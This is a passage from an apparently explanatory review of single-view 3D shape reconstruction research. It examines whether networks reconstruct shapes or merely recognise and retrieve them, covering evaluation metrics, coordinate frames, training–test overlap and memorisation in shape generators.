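Here F₁(x) is the share of the first method's scores that are no higher than x, and F₂(x) is the same for the second method. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both samples came from the same distribution. By convention, researchers call a difference significant if p is below 0.05.

Most pairs of a network and a baseline showed no significant difference in the vast majority of classes. Matryoshka and retrieval, for example, differed significantly in only a few classes, including chairs. According to the study's abstract, the networks are "statistically indistinguishable" from the baselines, a sign that the networks perform image classification rather than reconstruction.

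That inference is too strong, because a test that is not sensitive enough can miss a real difference. This test evidently lacked the sensitivity, since it found no significant difference between retrieval and the oracle in about half the classes, although the oracle was clearly better overall.

Showing that two methods are equivalent takes a different kind of test. Researchers first choose the largest difference they would consider unimportant, such as 0.02 in mean IoU. They then check whether the whole range of plausible differences lies within that limit. If the range runs from −0.01 to 0.01, the methods are equivalent for practical purposes. If it runs from −0.10 to 0.10, the difference isn't significant either, but one method could still be much better.

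A more serious problem is that the researchers apparently ran the test on the heights of the 50 bars in each histogram instead of on the IoU scores. Across all 55 classes, the printed p-values take only about 14 different values, such as 0.36, 0.51, 0.68 and 0.84. The test gives exactly these values when each sample contains 50 numbers, because D must then be a multiple of 0.02. Samples of IoU scores would not all contain 50 numbers, because the classes vary greatly in size.

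The heights alone don't show which score each bar stands for. In a histogram with five bars, ordered from the lowest IoU to the highest, a good method might have heights of 0, 0, 1, 3 and 6, and a bad one 6, 3, 1, 0 and 0. Both lists contain the same numbers, so the test would find no difference. If the researchers ran the test this way, the p-values provide very little evidence about whether the methods scored alike. The histograms themselves are better evidence, and Tatarchenko and colleagues describe those of the networks and baselines as "surprisingly similar".

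### Comparing the methods object by object

Two methods could work differently and still produce identical histograms, because a histogram does not record which object received which score. The IoUs that the study prints for a motorcycle and four other sample objects are enough to illustrate this.

| Object | AtlasNet | OGN | Matryoshka | Clustering | Retrieval | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
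| Motorcycle | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Object A | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Object B | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Object C | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Object D | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Average | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

Matryoshka and retrieval have the same average on these objects, but their scores differ by 0.25 on object C and by 0.30 on object D. OGN and clustering also have the same average, and their scores differ by at most 0.05 on any object. Five hand-picked objects are not enough to show how any network works, but if the same pattern held across the whole test set, it would suggest that OGN behaves like the clustering program and that Matryoshka does something different from retrieval.

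On object D, Matryoshka scored 0.69 and the oracle 0.47. The oracle always picks the best training shape, so a program that returns only stored shapes can never beat it. Matryoshka's output was therefore not a copy of any training shape, though it may have been a blend of several. Counting how often each network beats the oracle would be an easy way to test the claim that networks merely retrieve.

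Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, developed a more general comparison for image classifiers. They count how often two systems are both right or both wrong on the same image, and then correct for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

To apply this to 3D shapes, researchers could count an output as right if its IoU is above 0.5. Suppose a network is right on 50% of objects and retrieval on 45%. If their successes were unrelated, they would both be right or both be wrong on 0.50 × 0.45 + 0.50 × 0.55 = 50% of objects. Agreement on 50% of objects would therefore give a κ of 0, and agreement on 90% would give 0.8.

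This measure can show differences that accuracy does not. On ordinary photographs, people and image-classifying networks had nearly the same accuracy, about 96%. On line drawings, and on images that combined one object's shape with another's texture, people's errors overlapped with the networks' errors barely more than expected by chance. The networks' errors overlapped strongly with one another's.

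A high κ would still not prove that two systems use the same method. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, which sort a list through different steps but always produce the same result. In 3D vision, some objects are also harder than others for any method, so a reconstruction network and a retrieval program might both fail on an oddly shaped lamp for different reasons.

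A stronger test would compare the outputs with each other as well as with the true shape. Suppose a network and the retrieval program both score 0.5 on a chair. If the IoU between their two outputs is 0.9, they have produced nearly the same wrong chair, which would be unlikely if the network were working from the cues in the image. If the IoU is 0.3, they have made different mistakes, and their equal scores are little evidence of how the network works. Researchers could repeat this for every test object. As a control, they could measure how closely the network's outputs resemble shapes retrieved for other objects in the same class.

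Researchers could also change the object without changing its class, much as Srikanth and Rudinger rewrote premises but kept the hypotheses unchanged. If one leg of a chair is made visibly shorter in the image, a network that reconstructs the object should shorten the same leg in its output.

### How far the conclusion reaches

Programs that could not build a new shape scored as well as the best networks of 2018, so a network's score on this benchmark was almost no evidence that it could reconstruct shapes. The steady rise in IoU since 2016 may have come partly or wholly from better recognition. Earlier papers could not have revealed this because they mostly compared networks with one another, as the first studies of motion prediction had done.

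The results also show that retrieval can work without the exact object in its collection. It came first even though the test shapes were separate from the training shapes. The way the shapes were aligned and scored helped, as did the close resemblance between many test and training shapes.

The evidence about the networks themselves is weaker. According to the study's abstract, they do "not actually perform reconstruction", but according to its introduction, they only rely primarily on recognition and show limited reconstruction abilities. The introduction's claim fits the results better. Recognition is enough to explain the scores, and the networks' outputs often looked like the clustering program's averages. But matching scores cannot show that a network ignores shading or perspective, and object D suggests that at least one network sometimes did more than look up a shape.

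Later work also made retrieval and reconstruction harder to separate. *Fostering Generalization in Single-view 3D Reconstruction* (2021) describes a program that splits a depth image into patches, finds the most similar patches in the training set and assembles the matching pieces of 3D shape. The results were roughly right but less smooth than a network's, and a simple version of the search took three hours per shape instead of about four seconds. The paper concludes that programs handle new categories of object by recombining local parts, whether with a network or by lookup. The lookup program relies entirely on stored examples, but it can produce a shape that is not in its collection, which the 2019 retrieval baseline could not do.

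## How the experimental procedure let recognition pass as reconstruction

Tatarchenko and colleagues attributed the success of their lookup and averaging programs to three features of the usual experiment. All the objects in a class faced the same way, the metric gave respectable scores to rough matches, and many test shapes closely resembled training shapes. They proposed changes to the orientation and the metric, but left changes to the dataset for later work.

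### Objects that all face the same way

A program can place its output in either of two coordinate frames. In an object-centred frame, every object in a class has the same standard orientation, so photographs of a car's front and side require the same output. In a viewer-centred frame, the output faces the way the object does in the photograph, so the program has to work out the object's pose as well as its shape.

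Nearly all networks of the time used an object-centred frame, which suits recognition. The wheels of almost every car occupy roughly the same voxels, so an average of many cars still looks like a car. If the cars faced in random directions, the average would be a shapeless lump. Memorising is also easier because every view of a training object has the same target shape. According to *Learning to Reconstruct Shapes from Unseen Classes* (2018), object-centred networks tend to do better on familiar classes because they "actually solve an easier problem".

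In *Pixels, voxels, and views*, Shin, Fowlkes and Hoiem (2018) trained the same kind of network in both frames. Its input was a depth image, which records the distance to each visible point. They tested it on three sets of 600 examples, each less familiar than the one before. The table gives the mean IoU.

| Test object | Object-centred | Viewer-centred |
|---|---|---|
| New view of a training object | 0.902 | 0.714 |
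| New object from a training class | 0.474 | 0.570 |
| Object from a class absent from training | 0.309 | 0.517 |

The object-centred network did very well on objects it had trained on and badly on new classes, as one would expect if it had memorised shapes. The viewer-centred network did better on all new objects, although it also had to get the pose right. In a related test on photographs, the object-centred network often produced a convincing shape from the wrong category. The viewer-centred network's mistakes were more often oversimplified shapes or slightly wrong poses.

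Tatarchenko and colleagues went too far in arguing that a network can generalise this well to new classes only by reconstructing, because an object-centred network has an unfair disadvantage on new classes. If it has never trained on pianos, it has no information about which side of a piano the dataset's builders chose as the front. It could produce exactly the right piano, turned by 90 degrees, and get a low IoU. This may explain some of the gap between 0.309 and 0.517. The viewer-centred network had a smaller lead on new objects from familiar classes, where the object-centred network does not have this disadvantage.

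Depth images also make the task easier than photographs do, since they give the visible surface directly. When Shin and colleagues trained on rendered colour images and tested on real photographs of familiar classes, the object-centred version of their main network scored slightly higher than the viewer-centred version, with an IoU of 0.414 against 0.379. They thought the viewer-centred shapes looked much more accurate, but the poses were sometimes wrong by 15 to 20 degrees, which lowers the IoU.

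Later experiments mostly favoured the viewer-centred frame for new classes. In *On the generalization of learning-based 3D reconstruction*, Bautista, Talbott and colleagues (2020) trained an existing network on colour images of cars, chairs and aeroplanes, and tested it on ten other classes. With one input image, its mean IoU was 0.226 in the object-centred frame and 0.286 in the viewer-centred frame. With five, the object-centred frame did better, at 0.239 against 0.207. The researchers combined the images by averaging the network's internal descriptions of them, which probably works poorly in the viewer-centred frame because each image calls for a different orientation.

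Even in a viewer-centred frame, objects usually share an upright orientation. Thai, Stojanov and colleagues (2020), in *3D Reconstruction of Novel Object Shapes from Single Images*, trained networks on 13 classes and tested them on 42 others, supplying the true depth and direction of the visible surfaces. With upright objects, the object-centred network had an IoU of 0.58 on the new classes and the viewer-centred one 0.74. When the researchers tilted the test objects at random, the viewer-centred network's IoU fell only to 0.70, but its score on a stricter surface measure fell from 0.51 to 0.38. A network that had also trained on tilted objects scored 0.51 on that measure. Part of the accuracy of the viewer-centred network trained only on upright objects therefore depended on the test objects being upright too.

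### What happened to retrieval in the new frame

Tatarchenko and colleagues repeated their comparison in a viewer-centred frame. They rotated each 3D model to match each of its five images, which gave every program five target shapes per object instead of one. The mean IoU of OGN and Matryoshka Networks fell slightly, and the retrieval program's fell further.

This result suggests that the two networks were doing something other than looking up shapes, but the new frame also put retrieval at a disadvantage that has little to do with recognition. The program could return a shape only in an orientation it had stored. If the five stored directions are random, the closest one is on average 30 degrees off from the direction in a test image. The program could sometimes avoid this problem by choosing a similar object that faced the right way, but a network could produce any orientation in between.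 The researchers also noted that the retrieval program had less learning capacity for each object because there were five times as many targets.

A more sophisticated program could still rely on recognition by identifying the object, estimating its pose, and rotating a stored shape to fit. The researchers tried to extend their clustering program this way by adding a network to estimate the viewpoint, but failed because the standard orientation means something different for each class. A separate pose estimator for each class might have worked. Changing the frame makes plain lookup harder, but a good score in a viewer-centred frame does not prove that a network reconstructs.

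The change has other drawbacks. *Single-view 3D Mesh Reconstruction for Seen and Unseen Categories* (2022) notes that viewer-centred output is ambiguous in scale and depth, since a small object nearby can look the same as a large one further away. Object-centred shapes are also easier to use in later work such as editing.

### Why a high IoU can hide a wrong surface

IoU compares the voxels that two solids fill, and most of the voxels in a bulky object are in its interior. What distinguishes one solid object from another is its surface. Suppose the true object is a solid cube 40 voxels wide in a grid 128 voxels wide, and a program predicts a cube 36 voxels wide with the same centre. The predicted cube lies entirely inside the true one, so

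IoU = 36³ ÷ 40³ = 46,656 ÷ 64,000 = 0.73

This would have been an excellent score in the 2019 study, where even retrieval scored below 0.43 on half of the objects. Yet every point on the predicted surface is at least 2 voxels (1.6% of the grid's width) from the true surface.

A program that recognises a car and returns a typical one gets the bulk of the car roughly right, which raises its IoU. Wrong details lower the score only a little, even though the program would have to examine the image to get them right. Tatarchenko and colleagues compared one car model with several other shapes and found that even a shape with an IoU of 0.59 could differ from it considerably. At the lower scores common in the study, a slightly higher mean IoU does not show that a program produced better shapes.

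With thin objects, IoU can be misleading in the opposite direction, because a close match can score low. Suppose the true object is a wide plate 2 voxels thick, and the prediction is the same plate shifted by 1 voxel along its thickness. The plates share one layer of voxels out of three, so the IoU is only 0.33, although no part of the surface is more than 1 voxel out of place. Thai and colleagues show a thin-walled bowl that matches the original fairly well but has an IoU of 0.15.

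### Chamfer distance and the F-score

Some researchers were already measuring surfaces by taking sample points from them. The usual measure was Chamfer distance. If R is the set of points on the predicted surface and G the set on the true one, it is

CD = average distance from each point in R to the nearest point in G + average distance from each point in G to the nearest point in R

Lower is better, and identical sets score 0. But a few distant points can dominate the averages. Suppose 900 of 1,000 predicted points are exactly right, and the other 100 belong to a misplaced part. If those 100 points are 5 voxels from the true surface, the average distance from R to G is 0.5 voxels. If they are 20 voxels away, it is 2 voxels, although the same share of the surface is wrong. Tatarchenko and colleagues give an example in which two predicted chairs match the lower part of a true chair perfectly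 and get the upper part completely wrong, but have very different Chamfer distances.

They proposed using the F-score instead, which researchers already used for reconstruction from many photographs. It depends on a distance threshold d:

- Precision is the percentage of predicted points that lie within d of the true surface.
- Recall is the percentage of true points that lie within d of the predicted surface.
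- F-score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is low if a program adds parts that do not exist, and recall is low if it leaves parts out. For one aeroplane in the study, OGN had 94% precision and 64% recall because most of the surface it produced was accurate but parts of the aeroplane were missing. AtlasNet produced a complete aeroplane with misplaced parts, so it had 57% precision and 47% recall. The upper parts of the two chairs count as equally wrong under this measure, and both chairs have an F-score of 0.56.

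The F-score at 1% sets d to 1% of the width of the reconstructed volume, or 1.28 voxels in the 128-voxel grid. The predicted cube is at least 2 voxels from the true surface, so its precision, recall and F-score are all zero.

| Prediction | IoU | F-score at 1% | F-score at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube 36 voxels wide inside a true cube of 40 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Plate 2 voxels thick, shifted by 1 voxel | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |

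Doubling the threshold takes the cube from complete failure to a near-perfect score, so an F-score means little unless researchers report the threshold. Tatarchenko and colleagues recommended 1% or less, because at 2% the scores in their experiment were in the same uninformative range as the IoU scores. *SceneActBench* (2026), in which AI agents build furniture from pictures of a room, cites the 2019 study for its F-score but sets the threshold at 5% of each object's diagonal, at which the smaller cube would score 1.

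The choice of measure can also decide which program wins. In a 2017 competition, one team came first by IoU and another by Chamfer distance (Shao, Savva and colleagues, *Large-Scale 3D Shape Reconstruction and Segmentation from ShapeNet Core55*, 2017).

In the viewer-centred experiment, few shapes from any program reached an F-score of 0.5 at the 1% threshold, and retrieval was no longer clearly ahead. A single IoU average had hidden differences between the programs. AtlasNet beat even the oracle at thresholds above 2%, but it produced fewer highly accurate shapes than the other programs. OGN and Matryoshka Networks had good precision more often than the oracle did, but they missed more of the object.

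### A flaw in the proposed measure

Thai and colleagues found that a perfect reconstruction scores below the maximum of 1 on the F-score as the 2019 study computed it. The study sampled 10,000 random points from each surface. Two random samples from the same surface contain different points, and some points in one sample have no neighbour within 1% in the other. When Thai and colleagues compared ShapeNet models with themselves in this way, the average F-score was about 0.8.

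The size of the problem depends on the object. For n random points on a smooth surface of area A, the expected share of points with a neighbour within d is roughly

1 − e^(−nπd² ÷ A)

Here the volume is 1 wide, so d is 0.01. With 10,000 points, the share is 96% for a surface with an area of 1, but 41% for a box that fills the whole volume, which has an area of 6. Even a perfect copy of such a box would get an F-score of only about 0.41.

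This may explain some odd results in the 2019 study. For one loudspeaker, the oracle's shape had an IoU of 0.97 but an F-score of 0.48, and for one washing machine the figures were 0.93 and 0.39. The researchers concluded from the generally low F-scores that the task was "still far from solved". That was probably true, but the scores made it look further from solved than it was, especially for large boxy objects. The flaw matters less in comparisons between programs on the same object, because it lowers the highest possible score for all of them.

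Sampling more points fixes the problem. Thai and colleagues found the effect insignificant with 100,000 points, though scoring 10,000 shapes took about two hours. *Align-VAE* (2026) describes another solution, which is to measure the distance from each sampled point to the other surface instead of to points sampled from it.

Some recent evaluations also align the prediction with the true shape before scoring it. *Coarse3D* (2026) does this before computing Chamfer distance, and argues that ordinary IoU penalises an ambiguous pose even when the shape may be right. Alignment would have helped the viewer-centred networks whose poses were 15 to 20 degrees off. But it would also help a program that returns a stored shape facing the wrong way, so it removes much of the difficulty that a viewer-centred frame creates for retrieval.

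### Similar shapes in training and testing

A random split puts each 3D model in only one of the training and test sets, but similar models can still end up in both. ShapeNet contains many models that are nearly the same. The 2019 study put 70% of each class into training, so if a test chair has one near-copy, that copy has a 70% chance of being in the training set. With k near-copies, the chance that at least one is in the training set is 1 − 0.3^k, which is 91% for two copies and 97% for three. A program can then score well by finding the copy. Researchers later found a similar overlap in data for decoding images from brain activity.

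The oracle nearest neighbour scores well only if the training set contains shapes like the test shapes. It had a large lead in the object-centred test, so Tatarchenko and colleagues concluded that a typical test shape has a very similar counterpart in the training set.

The paper's examples suggest that how closely the oracle's shape matches the test object varies widely. The examples are one randomly chosen test object from each of the 55 classes. The oracle's shape has an IoU of at least 0.9 for 12 of them, including a clock, a bench and a cap that it matches almost perfectly. For 16 others the IoU is below 0.5, including a basket at 0.06. These examples give small classes as much weight as large ones, so they don't show how common near-copies are in the whole test set.

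Shao and colleagues, who organised the 2017 competition, had already tried to measure the effect. They removed test shapes that closely resembled a training or validation shape, and near-duplicates within the test set. This cut the test set by about a third, from 10,010 shapes to 6,785. They then scored each program on both versions. The lookup baseline returned the training shape whose image overlapped most with the test image.

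| Program | IoU, full test set | IoU, near-duplicates removed | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSP (network) | 0.383 | 0.347 | 9% |
| α-GAN (network) | 0.332 | 0.309 | 7% |
| DCAE (network) | 0.318 | 0.287 | 10% |
| 3D-R2N2 (network) | 0.249 | 0.230 | 8% |
| Lookup | 0.242 | 0.205 | 15% |

Every program did worse without the near-duplicates, and lookup lost the largest share of its score. The losses were modest, though, so exact or nearly exact copies explain only part of the programs' performance. Objects of the same kind still resembled one another. Two different saloon cars, for example, overlap a great deal without being near-duplicates.

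Lookup also came last in this 2017 competition, well behind the three competing networks. A lookup program came first two years later, although the data and image settings differed, so the scores aren't directly comparable. The 2017 result made lookup seem unable to compete because the baseline was weak. It compared images directly, without any training, while the 2019 program used a large trained network to choose the shape.

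Removing near-duplicates requires a good measure of similarity, and Chamfer distance or IoU may not be the best choice. In *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation*, Pu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested seven measures on 133 computer-generated shapes, checking by eye whether each measure found the training shape that the program had copied. The most accurate measure compared silhouettes from ten directions.

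They then used this measure to test whether programs that generate new shapes copy their training data. Real chairs can resemble each other, so a generated chair that is close to a training shape isn't necessarily a copy. The researchers therefore measured the distance to the nearest training shape for both the program's outputs and real shapes held out of training. If the outputs are closer, the program is probably copying. Two older generators of ShapeNet chairs, LAS-Diffusion and Wavelet Generation, produced near-exact replicas by this test, while two others produced new chairs. These programs do not reconstruct objects from photographs, but researchers could apply the same comparison to programs that do.

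A stricter remedy is to test on classes that are absent from training, as Shin et al. and Thai et al. did. A network then cannot succeed by returning a typical member of the right class, although it may still borrow from a similar class seen in training, as benches and chairs, for example, have a lot in common.

### Classes in which a network beat the oracle

Tatarchenko and colleagues also published the average F-score at 1% for each class in the viewer-centred frame. The best of the three networks in each class scored higher than the oracle in 22 of the 55 classes, tied with it in 7, and scored lower in 26. The table shows some of the classes with the clearest differences, along with chairs and mailboxes.

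| Class | AtlasNet | OGN | Matryoshka | Retrieval | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Filing cabinet | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Chair | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Mailbox | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Knife | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Guitar | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Pillow | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

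These results don't refute the claim that the networks only look up shapes, because the researchers chose the oracle's shapes by IoU, not by F-score. As the two cubes show, the shape with the highest IoU can have a poor F-score, so another training shape might have had a higher one. The mailboxes confirm that the oracle's F-score is not the highest that stored shapes can reach, since the retrieval program, which can return only stored shapes, scored 0.20 and the oracle 0.19.

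The oracle may not have been a reliable upper limit for IoU either. The retrieval program has a higher IoU than the oracle on six of the 55 printed examples. On one of these, a mobile phone, it scores 0.96 and the oracle 0.75. That would be impossible if the oracle had searched the same training shapes with exactly the same measure. Perhaps the search used coarser versions of the shapes, as other parts of the experiment did. The discrepancy also weakens the evidence from object D, on which Matryoshka beat the oracle, because the training set may have contained a better match than the one the oracle chose.

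Comparing the networks with the retrieval program avoids this difficulty. Matryoshka Networks had a higher average F-score than retrieval in 38 classes, a lower score in 14 and the same score in 3. Retrieval's lead in the original experiment therefore depended on the frame, the metric or both. The per-class table does not show which, because it gives no F-scores for the object-centred frame.

Many of the classes in which a network beat the oracle contain boxy objects, such as microwaves, cabinets, dishwashers and washing machines. This is probably because a network can adjust the height, width and orientation of a box, while retrieval can only return a stored shape unchanged. Adjusting a box to fit an image is a simple form of reconstruction, and neither of the 2019 baselines could do it. But a network could also get the right proportions by blending several boxes from its training set, with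 little use of shading or perspective.

Researchers could settle part of the question with a better oracle. For each test object, it would rotate every training shape into the true pose and choose the one with the highest F-score, using enough sample points to avoid the sampling flaw. A network that beat this oracle would have produced a more accurate surface than any training shape.

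## After 2019: when 3D networks recognise and when they reconstruct

Tatarchenko and colleagues showed that recognition was enough for a good score, but did not show how much each network relied on it. Later studies found that this reliance depends on the training data and the network's design. Some networks clearly beat retrieval, and some did fairly well on classes they had not been trained on. Even so, the papers on two leading image-to-3D systems of late 2025 leave retrieval out of their main comparisons.

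### The dispersion score

A metric that compares one output with one true shape cannot show whether a network returns averages, because an average chair may be a reasonable reconstruction from one photograph. The averaging becomes visible only when the network returns the same chair for photographs of many different chairs. Zhou, Shen and colleagues therefore measured how much a network's outputs differ from one another (*A Dataset-Dispersion Perspective on Reconstruction Versus Recognition in Single-View 3D Reconstruction Networks*, 2021).

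They first sort all the outputs on a test set into groups with an algorithm called K-medoids. It resembles the K-means algorithm behind the 2019 clustering baseline, but the centre of each group has to be one of the shapes in it instead of an average. The dispersion score is the average distance from a shape to the centre of its group:

dispersion score = (d(x₁, c₁) + … + d(x_N, c_N)) ÷ N

Here x₁ to x_N are the outputs, c₁ to c_N are the centres of their groups, and d is the Chamfer distance. Suppose a network produces three chairs and three tables, which form two groups. If the chairs are identical and the tables are identical, every distance is 0 and so is the score. If the other two chairs are 0.003 and 0.005 away from the central chair, and the other two tables are each 0.002 away from the central table, the score is 0.012 ÷ 6 = 0.002.

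Zhou and colleagues define pure recognition as assigning an image to a group of training shapes and returning that group's average. Every output is then the centre of its group, so the score is zero as long as there are at least as many groups as stored averages. They used 500 groups on ShapeNet, the same number as in the 2019 clustering baseline.

The 2019 retrieval baseline would not score zero, however. It can return any of thousands of shapes, so its outputs may vary almost as much as real objects do. Random errors also raise the score. So although a low score suggests averaging, a method can score high without reconstructing anything. Zhou and colleagues caution that the distinction between recognition and reconstruction has no "rigorous definition" and that their score may not suit every case.

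### From cubes to spheres

Zhou and colleagues expected more varied training images to push a network towards recognition, and more varied training shapes to push it towards reconstruction. To test this, they made 1,000 shapes between a cube and a sphere, each with one image. They trained 16 copies of a version of AtlasNet, each on a different selection of images and shapes, and tested them all on the same items.

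For eight of the copies, the training shapes were all close to either the cube or the sphere, while the images ranged from similarly clustered to evenly spread. The outputs clustered more when the images were more spread out. For the other eight, the images were always spread out and the shapes ranged from clustered to spread out. Here, more varied shapes led to more varied outputs.

If the training images cover the whole range but the shapes do not, an image of a half-rounded cube must be paired with a near-cube or a near-sphere. A network that learns these pairs well will return one or the other. When the images were clustered as well, the network had no examples in the middle, and it produced intermediate shapes there. The same network can therefore behave in either way, depending on its training pairs.

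Experiments on ShapeNet gave similar results. In one, the researchers kept the shapes in an object-centred frame and widened the range of viewpoints in the training images. The outputs became less varied, yet their Chamfer distance to the true shapes improved. A network's score can therefore improve while its outputs move closer to average shapes. Some of the variety in the outputs of networks trained on a narrow range may have been error, though, because the test images always covered the full range and so included viewpoints those networks had not seen.

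In another experiment, they made the training shapes more varied by switching to a viewer-centred frame. The table gives both measures in thousandths.

| Network | Dispersion, object-centred | Dispersion, viewer-centred | Chamfer distance, object-centred | Chamfer distance, viewer-centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSGN | 1.63 | 2.47 | 6.60 | 5.90 |
| FoldingNet | 2.39 | 3.34 | 7.26 | 5.84 |
| AtlasNet-Sphere | 2.83 | 3.60 | 7.12 | 5.40 |
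| AtlasNet-25 | 2.84 | 3.55 | 6.59 | 5.06 |
| True shapes | 5.68 | 5.68 | – | – |

The researchers turned the viewer-centred outputs back to the standard orientation before computing dispersion, so small pose errors would make the outputs seem more varied than they were. Pose errors cannot be the whole explanation, because the outputs also moved closer to the true shapes. The outputs of all four networks still varied much less than real objects. Using 18 views of each training shape instead of one narrowed this gap but did not close it.

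### A network that beat retrieval

*Detail Preserved Point Cloud Completion via Separated Feature Aggregation* (Zhang, Yan and Xiao, 2020) addresses the 2019 challenge in an appendix headed "Is our network just doing classification?" The task is shape completion, which means predicting the whole surface from a partial 3D scan. The retrieval baseline returns the complete training shape with the smallest Chamfer distance to the scan.

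Retrieval had an average F-score of 0.44 over eight classes. Four earlier networks scored between 0.62 and 0.69, and the two versions of the new network scored 0.74 and 0.76. Every network beat retrieval in every class.

This is good evidence that the networks did more than this baseline, but the baseline was weak. It was untrained, and it matched partial scans to complete objects by Chamfer distance, which penalises the right chair for having a back that the scanner could not reach. Completion is also easier than working from a photograph. A network can keep the scanned surface and add only what is missing, whereas retrieval discards the scan.

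Results on new classes support Zhang and colleagues more strongly. One version of their network had a Chamfer distance (in ten-thousandths) of 8.1 on familiar classes, 11.4 on new classes that resembled them, such as buses and beds, and 9.2 on dissimilar new classes, such as guitars and pistols. A network that depended on recognising the class should have done worst on the dissimilar objects, unless those happened to be easier to complete.

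Retrieval programs have also improved. In *Generalizing Single-View 3D Shape Retrieval to Occlusions and Unseen Objects*, Wu, Ritchie and colleagues (2024) trained one on artificial scenes with partly hidden objects and then on real photographs. It significantly outperformed earlier methods and could handle new objects in the photographs and new shapes in the database. A fair repeat of the 2019 comparison would need a retrieval program of this quality.

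### Classes absent from training

Early networks did badly on new classes. On 44 classes absent from the training data, *Pix2Vox* (2019) reports a mean IoU of 0.120 for 3D-R2N2, and 0.209 and 0.227 for two versions of its own network. *Learning to Reconstruct Shapes from Unseen Classes* shows that competing networks, given an object from a new class, return shapes from their training classes, as a program that only recognises objects would.

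Bautista and colleagues designed a network, 3D43D, to avoid this. Many networks compress the whole image into a single list of numbers, which makes them more likely to treat the object as a unit. 3D43D keeps a separate description of each part of the image. To decide whether a point in space is inside the object, it finds where that point would appear in the image and uses the description from there, along with the camera's position. If it has several images, it also measures how much their descriptions of the point differ.

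The researchers compared 3D43D with OccNet, an existing network they had also used to compare coordinate frames. They trained both networks on all 13 classes to test them on familiar classes, and only on cars, chairs and aeroplanes to test them on new ones. The table gives the mean IoU, with OccNet using its usual object-centred frame.

| Test objects | Input images | OccNet | 3D43D |
|---|---|---|---|
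| 13 familiar classes | 1 | 0.593 | 0.621 |
| 10 new classes | 1 | 0.226 | 0.356 |
| 10 new classes | 5 | 0.239 | 0.520 |
| Telephones (one of the new classes) | 1 | 0.052 | 0.271 |
| Telephones (one of the new classes) | 5 | 0.036 | 0.549 |

With one image, the two networks perform almost equally on familiar classes, so the usual test would have missed most of the difference between them. OccNet often reconstructed new objects as the nearest familiar kind, and giving it four more pictures of a telephone did not help. Bautista and colleagues suggest that extra views can make such a network more confident in the wrong object.

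Part of 3D43D's lead when given one image comes from its viewer-centred frame, which also helped OccNet. The comparison also lacks a retrieval baseline, so it does not show how well the best-matching car, chair or aeroplane would have scored. But the gap between two networks trained on the same classes is hard to reconcile with a blanket claim that networks recognise instead of reconstructing. The 2019 result is better read as a finding about three networks and the usual test of the time.

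### Do newer generators copy their training shapes?

Recent systems are generators, which can produce many different shapes for the same input, so they do not have to return averages. They could still copy individual training shapes, and a dispersion score would not reveal this. The December 2025 study by Pu and colleagues measured copying directly. Its silhouette measure, Light Field Distance, turns each outline into a list of numbers and adds up the differences between two objects' lists.

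To turn the distances to the nearest training shape into a single score, the researchers paired each generated shape with each real shape held out of training. They then counted the pairs in which the generated shape was farther from the training set. If U is that count, m the number of generated shapes and n the number of held-out shapes, the memorisation score is

Z = (U − mn ÷ 2) ÷ √(mn(m + n + 1) ÷ 12)

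A score of 0 means generated shapes were farther away in half the pairs, as expected without copying. A negative score means they were usually closer. With 100 shapes of each kind, as in the tests of existing generators, one can convert a score back into a percentage of pairs.

| Generator | Compared with | Z | Pairs in which the generated shape was farther |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAS-Diffusion, chairs only | ShapeNet chairs | −7.02 | 21% |
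| LAS-Diffusion, five classes | ShapeNet chairs | −4.93 | 30% |
| LAS-Diffusion, five classes | Its whole training set | 0.46 | 52% |
| Michelangelo | ShapeNet chairs | 9.25 | 88% |
| Michelangelo | Its whole training set | −0.33 | 49% |
| Trellis, largest version | Its whole training set | −2.19 | 41% |

Pu and colleagues conclude that older generators with small training sets copied heavily, while recent ones mostly produce new shapes. The second and third rows call for some caution, because a generator that copied chairs had an unremarkable score over all its classes. A high score can also result from poor quality, since a badly malformed chair is far from every real one. They therefore compared scores only between generators of similar quality in their own experiments.

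Those experiments used a text-to-3D network, in most cases trained on up to 50,000 objects. Copying increased when the same number of objects covered more classes, the text descriptions were more detailed or the network was larger. It decreased when the training set was larger, the internal description of each shape was longer or the training shapes were randomly rotated by quarter-turns.

Guidance strength, which sets how closely the output has to follow the text, had a less regular effect. Copying was greatest at a moderate setting of 3, where the network closely reproduced a training lamp from its description. At higher settings, it tended to focus on one part of the description, such as the base or the shade.

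Some of these effects are smaller than they look from the scores. Quarter-turns moved the score from −3.12 to −1.66 at similar quality. With the 2,500 shapes of each kind used in these experiments, that is a change from about 47.5% of pairs to 48.6%. An average so close to 50% means that the network may produce a few exact copies but does not usually copy.

The study does not establish how well these systems use a photograph. The researchers gave Trellis text descriptions from its training data, which makes copying more likely than new descriptions would. A generator that ignored half of what a photograph showed could also produce a shape unlike any in its training set.

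### How developers test image-to-3D systems now

Evaluations now rely heavily on human judgement. For *Seed3D 2.0* (2026), 60 people with experience of 3D modelling compared outputs for more than 200 images. They preferred its textured objects in 69.0% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the competitor. People can prefer an object for its good finish as well as its faithful shape, and retrieved shapes had the best finish in 2019.

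*Native and Compact Structured Latents for 3D Generation* (2025), which builds on Trellis, used 100 AI-generated pictures to keep the test separate from the training data. But an object in a new picture, such as an office chair, may still closely resemble one of the roughly 800,000 objects in the training set. Invented objects have no true 3D shape, so the paper relies on human votes and on networks that rate how well a shape matches a picture. The new system won 66.5% of the votes for textured objects, but led the next best system by only 0.436 to 0.427 on one of the automatic measures.

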